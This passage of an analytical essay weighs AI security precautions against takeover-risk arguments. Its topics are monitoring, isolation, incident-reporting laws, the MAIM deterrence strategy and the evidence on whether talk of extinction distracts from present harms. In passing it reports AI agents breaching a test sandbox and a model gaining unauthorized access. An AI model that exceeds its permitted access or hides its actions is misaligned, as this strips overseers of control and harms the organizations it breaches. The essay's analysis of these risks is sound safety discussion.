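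Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea, which they attribute to the safety community, that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic because there is no end to what they might do. They would rather identify particular risks and defend against each one. The most urgent is hacking, which agents can carry out by themselves, and they also mention biological weapons and military AI. This approach gives defenders specific tasks, but it could miss a danger that nobody had identified. Least privilege partly solves this because it limits an agent without anyone having to predict what it would do.

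Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list several things they got wrong in 2025. They paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing AI, before wide release, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking. "AI as Normal Technology", their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that people could remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now call for urgent work on both policy and technology. This isn't quite a reversal, since urgent measures needn't be drastic.

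They think their continuity hypothesis has held up, because the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. If this continues, people will have warnings before a disaster. However, a well-hidden incident would not have become known. Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI missed the ones it had before the attack.

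This may be why Kapoor and Narayanan put so much weight on how AI companies run themselves. They want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and they see company governance standards as an important way to set the pace of AI development. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a similar idea from safety engineering by treating people, organizations and machines as parts of one control structure. Someone using that method to study the July attack would examine the agents and the sandbox, and also why the staff on call advised against stopping the test.

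### Which precautions serve both views?

The table compares the main proposals, including a plan for states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence.

| Measure | Value for ordinary security | Dependence on the larger argument |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Less for an intruder or a faulty agent to reach | Very little |
| Isolation | Failures stay inside the test environment | Very little, except for the costliest forms |
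| Logging and monitoring | Staff can notice and investigate a breach | Very little |
| Incident reporting | Other organizations can learn from a failure | Very little |
| Alignment research | Agents attempt fewer breaches | Moderate, and strong for research on superhuman systems |
| Slowing development | Defenders have more time to fix flaws | Strong, for a general slowdown |
| Threats of sabotage between states | Little, and possibly harmful | Very strong |

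Companies could do much better on the measures that serve both views. An OpenAI employee told Booth in July that the company carefully monitored its internal coding agents but did not, by default, monitor models during tests. Anthropic discovered that its Mythos model had gained unauthorized access when the model emailed one of the company's researchers. Better monitoring would help in such cases, whatever the reason for the model's behaviour.

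Incident reporting is even less controversial in principle, but the law requires very little of it. According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large AI companies disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the July attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, says the version legislators passed would have required disclosure, and that the final version doesn't because companies lobbied against the requirement. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) also finds deep flaws in AI companies' security and in the rules that govern them.

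A security team would want a lower threshold because small breaches reveal weaknesses that other companies may share. People who fear a takeover would also want one, because small incidents may be the only warning they get.

The two views can still call for different levels of spending, because the decision can depend on a tiny probability that nobody knows how to measure. Suppose strict isolation costs $10 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $100 million breach from 5% to 1%. It prevents $4 million in expected losses a year, so it isn't worth the money. If it also reduces the annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000, it prevents another $100 million a year and is well worth the money. If that reduction is only one in a million, it prevents another $1 million a year, and isolation again costs more than it saves.

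Isolation also has limits. The OpenAI employee told Booth that nobody can patch every weakness a creative AI might find. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network favors stronger containment, but thinks people should prepare for the possibility that even the best practices aren't good enough.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, discuss an argument that ordinary precautions would make special work on AI takeover unnecessary. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as careless design, reckless use or weak regulation, which people have good reasons to correct anyway. Swoboda and colleagues accept that correcting these failings would reduce many serious risks, but they think people may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Like Yampolskiy and Spellchecker,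 they also think people would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence.

### Alignment research and slowing down

Alignment research is useful even if superintelligence never arrives. Astra's good behavior in OpenAI's follow-up test, for example, benefits ordinary security. The argument about superintelligence matters most for research on how people could supervise systems that understand far more than they do. A company that expected AI to remain roughly as capable as its staff would have much less reason to fund that research.

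NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, worries that companies won't learn to control AI in time if they keep racing. "In time" implies a deadline, a level of AI ability beyond which a failure would be permanent. If there is no such level, companies can keep learning from their failures, and a general slowdown is harder to justify because it would also delay medicines and other benefits.

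A limited delay doesn't require a deadline of this kind. If a new model can find thousands of flaws, holding it back for a few months gives maintainers a chance to patch some of them. But this is a reason to delay only a model with a particular dangerous ability, and only until defenders have caught up.

### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government would have a reason to stop a rival that was close to building a superintelligence, whether or not the rival could control it. Losing control would put everyone in danger, while keeping it could let the rival dominate everyone else.

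Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state racing for dominance must expect others to sabotage its project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The threats escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. To keep a crisis under control, they want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centers far from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

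They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped.

Attacking another country's data center could start a war, so the threat makes sense only if allowing the project to continue would be worse. That requires strong versions of the first and sixth premises, about an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think that running such an effort at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. But MAIM doesn't depend on misalignment, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would also alarm a rival.

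It is unclear when a state should act. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI takes over research gradually, so a government might attack a harmless project or wait too long. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this difficulty and list setting thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

MAIM can also conflict with ordinary security. It works only if data centers stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues favor understandings between states not to fortify them. They note that an intelligence agency can spy on most AI companies with only an unknown flaw in the messaging software or phones that employees use. But they also want these companies to keep model weights away from terrorists, who could use the same flaw. A company's security team would fix the flaw at once, but a foreign government that relied on MAIM would prefer it to remain.

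The threat of sabotage would not have prevented the July attack, since no government or company had ordered it. The strategy's more conventional security measures, such as tracking AI chips and protecting model weights, would be worthwhile if AI could help a small group attack a power grid, even if superintelligence were impossible.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Part of Guerrero-Saade's complaint is that arguments about doom distract businesses from strengthening their systems and policymakers from discussing new solutions. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly argues that the terms people use for AI misdirect public concern. This charge predates the 2026 incidents. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

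Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from several such articles. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the real harm AI does today, and the conclusion is that talk of existential risk is a distraction.

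Swoboda and colleagues dispute every step of the argument. They think the release of ChatGPT more simply explains the rise in both investment and worry. Executives in other industries have long dominated policy discussions, and tobacco companies did so by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, which suggests that concern about catastrophe had not distracted him from more immediate harms. They also deny that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another.

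The researchers concede that some distraction is possible. A company could talk abstractly about future systems while playing down the harm its products do now, and some measures against present harms, such as removing biased material from training data, might not reduce existential risk. Risto Uuk, one of the researchers, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he isn't neutral. But it is reasonable for them to ask for evidence of cause and effect.

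The disclosure laws in California and New York are a newer and more awkward case. Both set their thresholds at catastrophe, so a serious break-in at a real company fell below them. This looks like the fourth effect. But if Bores is right about the New York law, its threshold is that high because companies lobbied for fewer obligations rather than because of an obsession with extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers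 then asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential threats worked as intended. Compared with the control group, people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The evidence of distraction is much weaker:

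| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, study 1 (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, study 3 (1–5 scale) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, study 2 (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, study 3 (1–10 scale) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, study 2 (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, study 3 (1–10 scale) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

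A *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their *p*-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Only one result suggests that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not replicate this effect. Its respondents also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

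*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is justified because concern is not the same as money or policy attention. Someone filling in a survey can give two risks a nine out of ten, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage. The present harms that most worried respondents included bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results are weak evidence about whether talk of extinction makes a hospital slower to patch its computers. Researchers would have to follow budgets,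 staff and legislation over several years to find that out.

Distraction should be less of a problem where the two views call for the same work. Improving an AI company's logs helps against both kinds of threat, but an engineer who moves from patching software to studying hypothetical superintelligences gives up near-term security work to do so. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue for a broad portfolio of defenses, of which alignment is only one part. They think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

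### Can present AI raise existential risk?

The distraction argument treats present harms and existential risks as competing concerns. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) propose in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that some present harms could make an existential catastrophe more likely. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that raises the chance of such a catastrophe or makes people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

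They trace several paths that don't require superintelligence:

- Competition over AI increases tension between nuclear powers, and AI-assisted hacking gives one of them better access to the other's secrets. Either could make a first strike more likely.
- Social media algorithms spread false information and deepen political divisions, and a society then responds badly to a deadly pandemic.
- AI surveillance helps a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. If such a regime became global and permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe in its own right.

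Suppose the chance of a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers is 1% this century, and AI-assisted hacking raises it to 1.1%. AI would have added 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, even though no AI system had goals of its own. These numbers are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give none. They present their idea as a hypothesis and deliberately leave out ways AI might reduce the same risks, so their paper can't show whether the overall effect is large, or even whether it is harmful.

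If they are right, some ordinary security work also reduces existential risk. For example, protecting a nuclear early-warning system from hackers would be worth doing whether the intruder was a spy, a criminal or an AI agent looking for the answers to a test.
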